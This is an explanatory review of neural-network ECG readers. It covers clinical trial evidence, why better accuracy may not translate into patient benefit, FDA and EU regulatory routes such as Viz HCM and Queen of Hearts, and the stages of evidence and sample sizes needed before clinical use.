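The system would find 14 more heart attacks but raise 82 more false alarms. Ordinary patients' recordings may be easier to classify than those 118, in which case both false-alarm counts would be lower. Choi and colleagues could not measure how many extra consultations, scans or catheterisations the alerts caused. They found that 57.6% of patients had an artery opened on days with the system, compared with 51.2% on other days, but some of that difference may be because patients on the system days were more urgent cases.

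The review that describes ARISE cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of clinical alerts. Those alerts were not specifically about ECGs, and the override rate for a network would depend on how often it was right. If a network flagged a minor finding on every second ECG, doctors could miss a rare urgent finding.

### Why a better reading may not help the patient

A network can improve a patient's health only if it finds something the doctor would have missed, the doctor believes it, and the resulting treatment works. Most of the gain in accuracy can be lost at these steps. Suppose doctors miss 20 of every 100 heart attacks, and a network detects 15 of those 20. If doctors act on 10 of the 15 alerts, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of these patients, the network prevents one death per 200 heart attacks. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, a trial would need about 55,000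 heart attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit. Finding no difference in deaths in Busan is therefore weak evidence that the system has no effect on survival.

Sometimes the doctor would have made the diagnosis without the system. This may be why the Busan system saved little time in patients with chest pain, whom doctors already suspect of having a heart attack. A network that accurately detects atrial fibrillation may also add little in a cardiology ward, where few cases go unnoticed.

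In other cases, the extra finding leads to no action. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial that used machine learning to choose people for atrial fibrillation screening. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the screening group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.73). Among those who took the test, the rate was 9.41%. This higher rate does not prove that the screening works, because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who do not. However, low attendance would make even a very accurate system less effective.

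A new diagnosis may also come too early or too late to help the patient. The main outcome in the three trials of low ejection fraction was diagnosis, not survival or hospital admissions. Doctors have effective drugs for the condition, so earlier diagnosis could well help, but some of the extra patients diagnosed may have mild disease that would have caused no problems for years.

ARISE and the mortality trial avoided several of these problems. Both sent a specific warning to a physician who was responsible for the patient and could act at once. In ARISE, the treatment was also known to work better when given sooner, and false alarms were rare. Fourteen minutes is still a modest gain for patients who would have been treated anyway. The benefit could be larger for patients whose heart attack the doctors would otherwise have missed, but such patients are few, and the median treatment time barely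 reflects them.

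## What have regulators authorised, and on what evidence?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised both networks designed to detect a single heart condition and software that reports dozens of ECG findings. Its written testing requirements are stricter for the single-condition products. The most detailed evidence it has published is for Viz HCM, but that evidence measures accuracy on stored recordings and cannot show whether patients do better. In Europe, companies can sell broad ECG readers after an independent body has assessed them, and less of the evidence is public.

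### Why an ECG reader counts as a medical device

In US law, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and this includes software sold on its own. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that support doctors' decisions, such as one that matches a patient's record to a treatment guideline. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from recording equipment, so a program that reads ECGs is a device even if a doctor checks every report. A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside these rules if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis, even though users can upload photographs of ECGs to it.

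The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most ECG software is in class II, where manufacturers must follow general rules, such as reporting malfunctions, and often "special controls" written for that type of device. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest, regardless of its risk (FDA, *Classification of the Adjunctive Open Loop Fluid Therapy Recommender*, 2024). Class III normally requires a long approval process, which makers of ECG software avoid through the 510(k) or De Novo route.

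In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate (FDA, 2022). The two products must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the manufacturer shows that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. A rule-based ECG program can therefore serve as the predicate for a neural network.

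FDA sometimes refuses clearance. It first found that HeartBeam's software, which reconstructs a 12-lead ECG from the signals of a credit-card-sized recorder, was not substantially equivalent to its predicate. HeartBeam appealed, and FDA cleared the software in December 2025 for assessing arrhythmias, according to DAIC's *HeartBeam Earns FDA Clearance for 12-Lead Synthesis Software for Assessing Arrhythmia* (2026). The clearance letter, reproduced in Innolitics' *HeartBeam AIMIGo with 12-L ECG Synthesis Software System*, limits the finding of equivalence to the stated uses, so this clearance does not allow the company to sell the software for detecting heart attacks.

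The De Novo route is for a new type of device with no suitable predicate. FDA (2026) explains, in an order about another product, that it puts a device in class II when the general rules are not enough but it has enough information to write special controls. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, other manufacturers can use the product as a predicate for their own 510(k)s. FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request, and approves only products that go through the class III process, although companies often call all these decisions approvals.

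Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*, reports that 51 later clearances trace their predicates back to ECG software from one company, Monebo. Each new product needs a comparison only with its own predicate, so small losses in accuracy could add up over a long chain. If ten successive products each had a sensitivity one percentage point below the last, and FDA accepted each difference, the final product's sensitivity would be ten points below the original's. There is no evidence that this happened with Monebo's successors, and newer networks may well be better than the older programs. But a buyer cannot infer a product's accuracy from the finding of equivalence alone.

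### Viz HCM and the class it created

Viz HCM looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA granted its De Novo request on 3 August 2023, creating a class called "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". A final order of 11 September 2026 (Federal Register document 2026-18612) formally established the class at 21 CFR 870.2380. The order took effect that day, but the classification had applied since 2023 (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*).

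The FDA definition covers only software that suggests a patient may have one specific condition, as a reason for referral or further tests. The software does not provide a diagnosis, and the definition excludes software intended to detect arrhythmias.

#### The evidence behind Viz HCM

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* reports results in unusual detail. Viz.ai trained and tuned its network on 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 patients in the USA, Israel, Germany and Brazil. It tested the network on 3,196 stored ECGs from three Massachusetts hospitals, of which 291 came from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Sensitivity was 68.4% and specificity 99.1%.

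In the test set, 199 of 224 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 89%. That figure would have badly misled a doctor, because about 9% of the test cases had the disease, far more than in ordinary practice. FDA therefore recalculated the value for a population in which 0.2% have the disease and obtained 13.7%, or about one true case in every seven flags.

| Group | Cases with the disease | Detected | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
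|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brigham and Women's Hospital | 111 | 82 | 73.9% (65.0–81.2) |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 107 | 75 | 70.1% (60.8–78.0) |
| Salem Hospital | 73 | 42 | 57.5% (46.1–68.2) |
| Men | 152 | 114 | 75.0% (67.5–81.2) |
| Women | 139 | 85 | 61.2% (52.8–68.9) |
| White patients | 223 | 149 | 66.8% (60.4–72.7) |
| Black patients | 31 | 20 | 64.5% (46.9–79.0) |
| Asian patients | 15 | 11 | 73.3% (47.6–89.5) |

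The network missed 39% of the women with the disease and 25% of the men, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The threshold is a more likely cause than poor recognition of the disease in women, because the AUROC was slightly higher in women (0.979) than in men (0.971) and false alarms were rarer (0.5% against 1.3%). Women's scores therefore seem to be lower overall, and a separate threshold for women could close much of the gap. In Salem, by contrast, the AUROC was lower (0.948, against 0.982 and 0.986 at the other two hospitals), so the network ranked patients less well there.

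The samples for some ethnic groups are too small to establish much. Only seven Hispanic patients had the disease, and the network detected all seven. The FDA reports a confidence interval of 59.6% to 105.0% for that result, although sensitivity cannot exceed 100%.

The reference standard also has weaknesses. One cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart and any available scans, and a second cardiologist checked only 60 cases. A patient without scans counted as negative if the chart did not mention the disease, so a few apparent false alarms may have been undiagnosed cases. FDA also mentions the Cornell and Sokolow-Lyon criteria, rules for recognising a thickened left ventricle from the height of ECG waves. If the cardiologists relied on these, the reference standard was not fully independent of the ECG.

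The FDA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, because the disease is hard to diagnose and follow-up tests are fairly safe. It named false negatives as the main risk and considered the specificity high enough to address them, which seems mistaken because specificity measures false positives. The network missed 92 of 291 cases, and the protection for those patients is a warning that the absence of a flag does not rule out the disease.

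#### The special controls

FDA's special controls for the class cover four areas, the first of which is clinical testing. The manufacturer must use real-world data that are independent of the training data and come from at least three geographically diverse sites, none of which supplied training data. The test must include enough cases to estimate accuracy in each important subgroup, including those defined by demographics, illness and type of ECG machine. The manufacturer must also explain how it established the correct diagnoses and justify its performance targets given the risks of follow-up tests.

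The second area is software. The manufacturer must describe the model and its inputs, test it within the system where it will run, and assess how differences between ECG machines affect the output. It must also describe how the software checks signal quality. This addresses some of the failures that DeepECG's developers found when they first tested it on outside recordings.

The third requirement is to test whether intended users misinterpret the output. Viz.ai tested 16 clinicians. All understood that they should not use a flag to make a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the flag during the session. The participants were cardiologists, and FDA reasoned that other doctors would be more inclined than cardiologists to refer a flagged patient, which is the software's purpose. The study did not measure whether doctors become less vigilant when no flag appears.

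The labelling must give the test results, the make-up of the training and test groups, the compatible equipment and any groups in which the software may work less well. A hospital can therefore check whether its patients and equipment resemble those in the test.

How strictly FDA applies these rules matters as much as their wording. Viz.ai's three test hospitals are all in or near Boston and belong to the same hospital group. If they meet the requirement for geographical diversity, a later product could also meet it with test hospitals in a single state.

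#### Other single-output products

The FDA gives separate product codes to different conditions within the class. The counts below come from *21 CFR 870.2380* by Innolitics, a consultancy that compiled them before EchoNext joined the list in June 2026.

| Product code | Condition | Products |
|---|---|---:|
| QXO | General code, first used for Viz HCM | 1 |
| QYE | Low ejection fraction | 5 |
| SAT | Pulmonary hypertension | 2 |
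| QXX | Coronary artery disease | 1 |
| SBQ | Risk of atrial fibrillation | 1 |
| SFR | High blood pressure | 1 |
| SHP | Cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart) | 1 |

FDA also has a code, SII, for a narrowed aortic valve. For leaking valves, FDA uses SIJ.

EchoNext estimates whether a patient has structural heart disease, a group of problems that includes faulty valves. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), whose researchers helped develop the software, announced its FDA clearance in June. RegDataLab's *QXO* lists EchoNext under the same product code as Viz HCM, with a decision date of 8 June. FDA evidently accepts a group of diseases as one condition if the software gives one answer for the whole group. A doctor then needs an ultrasound scan to find out which disease, if any, the patient has.

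Tempus ECG-PH, which the FDA cleared in August 2026, has a narrower use. It reports whether an ECG shows signs of raised pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The test is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness or swelling and no known history of the condition (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). It is not for paced rhythms or for monitoring a patient over time. Restricting it to people with symptoms should raise the positive predictive value.

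### Where a reader of many findings fits

A network that reports atrial fibrillation, bundle branch block and infarction does not qualify for the Viz HCM class because it reports more than one condition and some of them are arrhythmias. Such products instead enter the market as new versions of the electrocardiograph, an old device that FDA regulates in class II under 21 CFR 870.2340.

Innolitics' *Cardiology AI* counts 97 cleared cardiology products that use AI, of which 48 analyse ECGs. It reports that automated readers typically use the product codes DPS and MHX, and describes them as successors to decades-old rule-based software, with deep learning replacing the rules. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* lists AccurECG 2.0, an automated interpretation system, as an electrocardiograph, with DPS as its main code and DQK as a second. FDA received the application on 29 July 2025 and found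 the product substantially equivalent on 22 December. DAIC's *AccurKardia Secures FDA Clearance for AccurECG Analysis System* (2026) describes the software as working with ECG equipment from different makers.

AliveCor's KAI 12L is the clearest example of a multi-label deep-learning reader. It works with a portable recorder that uses fewer leads than a standard ECG. AliveCor said that the first version could make 35 "determinations", 14 about rhythm and 21 about the shape of the waves, including acute infarction. In January 2026, the company announced clearance of a new version that adds five findings: a short PR interval, left and right axis deviation, and two patterns in which every second beat is premature. These would bring the total to 40, but HCPLive's *FDA Clears AI Program Powering Kardia 12L Electrogram* (2026) gives it as 39, so AliveCor may have merged or dropped one of the original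 findings.

AliveCor says it trained and validated the first version on more than 1.75 million ECGs from US medical centres. That figure combines training and validation, so readers cannot tell from it how many recordings were used for independent testing, how many patients in that test had an infarct, or who decided the correct diagnosis. These details matter most for acute infarction, because accuracy for infarction falls the most when a network has fewer leads.

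The special controls for Viz HCM do not apply to electrocardiographs. They require at least three independent test sites for software that flags one disease for further tests, but no explicit minimum number of sites applies to software that prints 39 findings a doctor may act on immediately. This is largely because computers were reading ECGs long before FDA had to write rules for neural networks, so manufacturers of new ECG software have many predicates to choose from. FDA can still ask for independent test sites and results by sex or race when it reviews a 510(k), and its reviewers may often do so.

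Equivalence with older software is also a modest target for some findings. At the Los Angeles hospital described earlier, doctors changed almost a third of 12SL's readings. A network could match 12SL and still make many errors on findings such as infarction.

#### What the technical standards test

FDA's *Diagnostic ECG Guidance (Including Non-Alarming ST Segment Measurement)* lists what manufacturers should include in a 510(k) for an electrocardiograph. Much of it concerns the equipment, including electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and resistance to environmental conditions. The international standard IEC 60601-2-25 covers the safety and basic performance of diagnostic electrocardiographs, including the accuracy of automatic measurements such as QRS duration. A neural network that derives diagnoses directly from voltages may not produce any such measurements to test.

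For rhythm analysis, manufacturers commonly use a US standard called EC57, which describes how to compare a program's results with expert annotations beat by beat. It standardises testing and reporting but does not set a minimum accuracy. Pooling beats from all patients can also overstate how well a program works for most of them. Suppose a program detects 890 of one patient's 900 premature beats, and five of the ten premature beats in each of ten other patients. Its pooled sensitivity is 94% (940 of 1,000 beats), but its sensitivity is 50% for ten of the eleven patients.

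DeepRhythmAI, which analyses long recordings from portable devices with one or two leads, went through this kind of testing. Innolitics lists EC57 and IEC 60601-2-47, a standard for portable recorders, as the acceptance criteria for its May 2025 clearance. It reports only that the software met all requirements, and gives no sensitivity or specificity. The test recordings came from the manufacturer's own database, as did those for a later version, which Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* describes as using convolutional and transformer models. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests because the database is private, and neither standard covers whether a program can recognise an infarct on a 12-lead ECG.

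### Queen of Hearts

Powerful Medical, the Bratislava company that Herman co-founded, makes Queen of Hearts, a network for detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The FDA granted the network's De Novo request in early September 2026. Powerful Medical (2026) describes it as the first FDA-authorised AI system for detecting acute heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist. This "first" is a narrow one, because KAI 12L already had clearance to report acute infarction.

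Doctors usually decide whether to open an artery immediately by comparing ST elevation with fixed limits. Some patients with a blocked artery do not reach those limits but have other signs, such as unusually large T waves soon after the blockage. Powerful Medical's European software puts these "STEMI equivalents" in the most urgent of its three categories, together with ordinary ST-elevation heart attacks. The network also has to recognise harmless patterns that resemble a heart attack. One system might therefore find more blocked arteries and also reduce unnecessary call-outs of the emergency team.

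FDA granted Queen of Hearts a De Novo, which means it saw the product as a new type of device. If the product had fitted the Viz HCM class, the company could have used a 510(k). The new device type will have its own special controls, and Queen of Hearts can serve as a predicate for competitors. FDA does not seem to have published its decision summary yet, so the public cannot yet examine the precise US indications, the test results FDA relied on or the new special controls, as it can for Viz HCM.

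In its instructions for an earlier version, Powerful Medical said the model was intended for adults with chest pain or equivalent symptoms, and warned that a negative result does not rule out further tests. The company had not tested that version in anyone under 18.

#### The US studies

The main US study covered 1,032 patients at three hospitals between January 2020 and May 2024. Each had a suspected heart attack with ST elevation that triggered the emergency procedure. The researchers later ran each patient's first ECG through the network and used angiography and blood tests to establish who had had a heart attack (American College of Cardiology, *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting*, 2025). Those tests are a much better reference standard than a cardiologist's reading of the same ECG. The network identified 92% of the true heart attacks (PMcardio, *AI-Powered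 Electrocardiogram Improves Heart Attack Detection and Could Help Save Lives Faster*).

UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) also reports that the network raised far fewer false alarms than standard triage. This result was almost inevitable because every patient in the study had already triggered the emergency procedure, so everyone without a heart attack counted as a false alarm under standard care. Even if the network had flagged all of them, it would only have matched standard care. The size of the reduction is still informative, but it does not show how many false alarms the network would raise among ordinary emergency patients, most of whom do not trigger the procedure.

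The 92% figure has a similar limitation, because the study left out heart attacks that never triggered the procedure. Suppose doctors recognise 80 of 100 heart attacks, and the network detects 92% of those but only half of the 20 that doctors miss. Its overall sensitivity would then be 84%. Hospitals would also most want the network's help with the heart attacks that doctors miss.

The study was not fully independent of Powerful Medical. UC Davis Health describes it as led by UC Davis, but the company's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* names Herman, the company's chief medical officer, as lead author.

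Powerful Medical's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Powered ECG Analysis* (2024) reports an earlier analysis of records from the Midwest STEMI Consortium, a regional network of US hospitals. It says the model identified 89% of patients who needed urgent treatment and reduced unnecessary catheterisations by 28%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what doctors do when the model is negative. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients sent for emergency catheterisation need it and 200 do not. If doctors followed the model, they would avoid 56 unnecessary procedures but withhold urgent treatment from 88 patients who needed it. If they used the model only to send additional patients for catheterisation, they would avoid this harm but would not prevent any unnecessary procedures.

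#### Trials and outside opinion

In October 2025, Powerful Medical (2025) announced positive results from a randomised trial called DIFOCCULT-3. However, the announcement refers readers to an article on the trial's design, which cannot show whether patients benefited. Until the full results are available, the trial adds little to the evidence from stored recordings.

In 2025, Shroyer and colleagues compared the network with emergency physicians and cardiologists on ECGs with STEMI equivalents and harmless mimics. REBEL EM, an emergency-medicine site that reviewed the study, describes these as some of the most challenging ECGs in heart-attack care. The test shows whether the network or the doctors read difficult ECGs better, but not how often each would be right among consecutive patients. Two of the seven researchers, Meyers and Smith, were also among the doctors who proposed classifying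 heart attacks by whether an artery is blocked, the idea on which the network is built.

Outside criticism has so far focused on how the software will work in practice. Yesil (2026) warns in *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks* that emergency departments already have too many alerts, and that clinicians will ignore this one if it is often wrong. The concern is reasonable because the US study included no ordinary emergency patients, so its results cannot resolve it.

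FDA had also given Queen of Hearts Breakthrough status in 2025. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* explains that this status speeds up development and review of products for life-threatening conditions. The product must still meet the usual standards, so the status is not additional evidence that it works.

### Changing a network after authorisation

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for developers of neural networks, who can retrain them whenever they collect more recordings. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA authorise certain future changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve.

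In its decision on a product outside ECG reading, FDA describes a change control plan that requires a risk analysis for each change, followed by tests of the algorithm alone and of the complete system. The manufacturer must keep training and test data separate, use expert labels and meet targets fixed beforehand. An order by FDA (2026) creates a class of radiology software whose definition includes a change control plan. A cardiac MRI program cleared in September 2026 also has one, and Hodson (2026) explains in *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* that its models can improve within set limits without a new submission each time.

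A plan for a multi-label ECG reader would need separate targets for important findings, because an average could hide a large fall in sensitivity for infarction. A company that wanted to fine-tune its network for each hospital would also need to include this in the plan, with a way to test every local version.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A literal reading could put software that misses heart attacks in class III, but classification depends on the intended use and on how directly doctors rely on the output.

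Powerful Medical lists its PMcardio platform, which includes Queen of Hearts, as class IIb. The company advertises more than 50 ECG findings for the European product, but its US De Novo authorisation is for the heart-attack model. According to BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with ''electrocardiogram''*, AliveCor's portable system with KAI 12L received a European CE mark in April 2026.

For classes IIa and above, a notified body must assess the product before the manufacturer can add the CE mark. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities have authorised. They review the manufacturer's quality system and its clinical evaluation, which is the evidence that the product is safe and performs as claimed. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring the product once it is on sale. The Regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance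 only for implants and class III devices, so a European doctor using a class IIb reader may have no official equivalent of FDA's tables for Viz HCM.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. This covers nearly all diagnostic ECG networks. Their developers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check that training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Notified bodies can check these requirements as part of the existing medical-device assessment. Hospitals' duties will include assigning trained staff to oversee the system.

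These duties apply to ordinary ECG readers from 2 August 2028, the date that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 set for AI in medical devices and other products already covered by EU safety law. They apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A company that sells a network that detects heart attacks specifically for deciding which patients doctors see first could therefore have to comply eight months earlier. Products already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a network that a company seldom updates could remain exempt for years.

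### Does authorisation show that patients benefit?

FDA's list of authorised AI products includes only those that have met its requirements before sale. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, this involves a focused review of safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies suit the intended use. Diagnostic software can count as effective if it identifies a disease accurately enough for that use, so a company does not necessarily have to show that patients live longer or avoid a hospital stay.

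The Viz HCM decision illustrates the difference. FDA counted the detection of an uncommon and easily missed disease as a benefit in itself. With its published accuracy, the network would give these results in 100,000 patients:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the disease | 137 | 63 | 200 |
| Without the disease | 859 | 98,941 | 99,800 |

Only some of the 137 would benefit, because doctors already know about some of these patients and others may have mild disease that needs no treatment. The number detected could also be lower than the table shows, because patients in the test had disease confirmed from their charts and scans, and people with unnoticed disease may have less obvious ECG changes. Meanwhile, 859 people would face the worry and cost of further tests, unless their doctors decided that the flag was wrong.

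Clearance permits a company to sell a particular product for a stated use, but it does not show that a hospital's doctors will respond to the product's reports as doctors did in the randomised trials of ECG networks. A trial showing that doctors made more diagnoses or treated patients sooner with one network does not establish the accuracy of another company's product.

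## What evidence should come before clinical use?

Before doctors act on a network's report of a finding, the developer and the hospital should know how accurately the network detects that finding in similar patients, how doctors respond to the report, and whether the system works on the hospital's own live recordings. They also need a prospective trial if the report changes urgent treatment, but much less evidence is enough for a minor finding. Accuracy on one finding doesn't reliably predict accuracy on another, so a network that covers 77 findings could be ready to report some of them years before others.

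### The stages of evidence

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Who receives the report of this finding, and what should they do? |
| External validation | Does the finished network detect the finding in hospitals that supplied no training data? |
| Reader study | Do clinicians read ECGs better with the network than without it? |
| Silent run | Does the system work on this hospital's live recordings? |
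| Prospective trial | Do patients do better when doctors receive the result? |
| Monitoring | Is the system still accurate? |

The intended use determines how accurate the network has to be. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) gives the example of a network that detects when the heart is pumping weakly. Its output should prompt an ultrasound scan, but it is not a diagnosis of heart failure or a reason to start treatment. A network that reports many ECG findings needs a similar statement of intended use for each one. For example, it might alert the on-call cardiologist to ST elevation within minutes but only list a minor axis deviation in the report. The hospital has a good reason to leave out any finding that nobody can link to an action.

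For external validation, developers should freeze the weights, the signal processing and every threshold before they see the test results. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* distinguishes external from prospective validation. An external test uses data from another hospital, country or type of ECG machine, but the recordings can be years old. In a prospective test, researchers write the plan before they collect the recordings, which may come from the hospital that developed the network.

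The same review describes a prospective study at several hospitals of a network that rules out heart attacks. Its sensitivity was 99.6%, and 99.1% of the patients it classed as low-risk had no heart attack. With a threshold this cautious, the network may class few patients as low-risk. If 20% of those tested had a heart attack, these figures would imply a low-risk group of only about 9%. The study did not test whether doctors could safely send those patients home sooner, which is the purpose of such a system.

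In a reader study, clinicians read ECGs with and without the network's report, ideally in random order and weeks apart. The readers should be the system's intended users, who may be emergency physicians rather than cardiologists. Wrong reports are the hardest part to study because, if the network is right on 98% of ECGs, a clinician who reads 200 sees only four wrong reports. Making half the reports wrong, as in the Brno experiment, would make readers wary. A better design uses many readers and places the wrong reports after a long run of correct ones.

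During a silent run, the network analyzes new ECGs as they arrive, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. This can expose faults that tests on stored recordings miss, such as a ward whose machine exports voltages in the wrong unit, or results that arrive after the patient has left. It also shows how many flags doctors would receive each day.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025, across all of medicine, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients, and without that check a silent trial tests little more than the data connection. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, calls silent trials "low-risk" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use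 in medicine*. One risk is that nobody sees the network flag a heart attack that the doctors have missed, so the hospital should decide beforehand whether a clinician outside the study will check urgent flags.

Only a prospective trial can show whether the alerts help patients. Researchers can randomise individual patients, but a doctor who treats both groups may learn from the alerts and get better at reading the control group's ECGs. Randomising whole teams or hospitals avoids this but requires more patients. The trial should count harms as well as benefits. The harms of a heart-attack alert include unnecessary catheterisations and delays for other patients while the emergency team is busy.

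### More evidence where errors do more harm

If a network misses a heart attack and the doctor trusts it, the patient may go home with a blocked artery. A false alarm may send someone for an unnecessary invasive procedure. Both errors are serious enough to justify every stage of evaluation before clinical use, including a trial.

A wrongly reported minor axis deviation usually wastes a few seconds of a doctor's time, and at worst leads to an unnecessary ultrasound scan. A trial large enough to detect any effect on patients' health would be a waste of money. An accuracy test and a silent run are enough, although the hospital should still limit the number of false reports. With 100,000 ECGs a year, a false-positive rate of 3% would put about 3,000 wrong statements into patients' records and make important findings harder to notice.

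Most findings fall between these two. This is one reasonable way to grade them:

| Finding | Harm of a miss | Harm of a false alarm | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | Death or lasting heart damage | Unnecessary emergency catheterisation | All stages, including a trial |
| Third-degree AV block | Collapse or death | Urgent referral | External validation, reader study and silent run; a trial if the alert bypasses the usual doctor |
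| Atrial fibrillation | A preventable stroke | Bleeding from unnecessary anticoagulants | External validation, reader study and silent run |
| Minor axis deviation | Usually none | Wasted time, occasionally a scan | External validation and silent run |

The grade also depends on how the hospital uses the output. A "normal ECG" label carries little risk if a cardiologist reads every tracing. If the hospital lets the software remove normal tracings from the cardiologist's list, a wrong "normal" can hide any of the findings in the table. In that case, the developer should report, for each urgent finding, how often the software labels tracings with that finding as normal.

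Average accuracy does not show which of a tool's findings a doctor can trust. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* compared one tool with manual readings in 681 patients. When the tool reported atrial fibrillation, it was right 96.6% of the time, but it missed most of the cases. It gave 82.2% of the patients no abnormal diagnosis, although 74% had inverted T waves and 53% had a depressed ST segment. A doctor could reasonably believe this tool when it reports atrial fibrillation but should not be reassured when it doesn't.

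QUADAS-3 is a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, reviewers who use it should assess each condition separately when a review covers several. This matters because a study can have a sound reference standard for atrial fibrillation and a poor one for infarction.

### How many recordings a test needs

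The number of positive cases determines how precisely a study can estimate sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3 cases, or 139 after rounding up. All of these must be people who have the finding. If researchers take patients as they come, with one ECG each, the total depends on how common the finding is:

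| Share of patients with the finding | Recordings needed | Time at 200 ECGs a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,390 | 7 days |
| 1% | 13,900 | 70 days |
| 0.5% | 27,800 | 139 days |
| 0.1% | 139,000 | almost 2 years |

These are minimum figures, because 27,800 recordings would contain 139 cases on average, and about half the time they would contain fewer. Researchers would need about 31,000 recordings for a 90% chance of finding at least 139 cases. Equally precise estimates for men and women separately would require twice as many cases. Narrowing the margin from 5 points to 2 would take 865 cases, or 173,000 recordings at a frequency of 0.5%. For a heart attack, the extra precision could be worth collecting more recordings, because an interval from 85% to 95% means the network might miss from 5 to 15 cases in 100.

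#### Enriched samples

Researchers can save a great deal of work by enriching a sample with positive cases from an archive. The positive predictive value is then higher than it would be in ordinary patients, as in the Viz HCM test, but researchers can recalculate it using the real frequency of the finding.

The choice of cases is harder to correct for. If researchers search old reports for "acute infarction", they find the infarcts that doctors recognised but not those they missed. Using healthy volunteers as the negatives leaves out patients without infarction whose ECGs resemble it and cause false alarms. A better sample would include every patient in whom angiography showed a blocked artery during a given period, whatever the ECG report said, and a random selection of other patients from the same emergency department.

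Enriching a test set with heart attacks also affects reader studies, because clinicians will look harder for heart attacks when one in eight tracings shows one than when one in 200 does.

#### When a test finds no misses

A network that misses no cases in a study may still miss some in clinical use. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 positive cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, after no misses in n positive cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for the miss rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). In the Belgian comparison with 12SL, the networks detected all 31 heart attacks with ST elevation, but their true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

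### What studies should report, and what they leave out

Four guidelines set out what researchers should publish at different stages. The broadest, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers following it should justify the size of the study, explain how they chose thresholds, describe how the training and test settings differ, and give results with confidence intervals for important groups of patients. If they gave extra weight to rare findings in training, they should also report whether they recalibrated the scores afterwards.

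STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes 18 new or modified items on the datasets, the AI test and its evaluation, and possible bias against some groups. DECIDE-AI applies to the first small-scale use with real patients and covers safety and human factors, meaning how clinicians work with the system.

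CONSORT-AI, published by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers should report which version of the software they used, how its output contributed to decisions, what errors it made and how they handled poor inputs. The guideline's example of a poor input is an ECG with too much movement artefact.

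A study can follow any of these reporting guidelines and still be weak. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality. For example, a developer who reports testing a network on 13 cases of atrial fibrillation has met the reporting requirement, even though 13 cases are too few.

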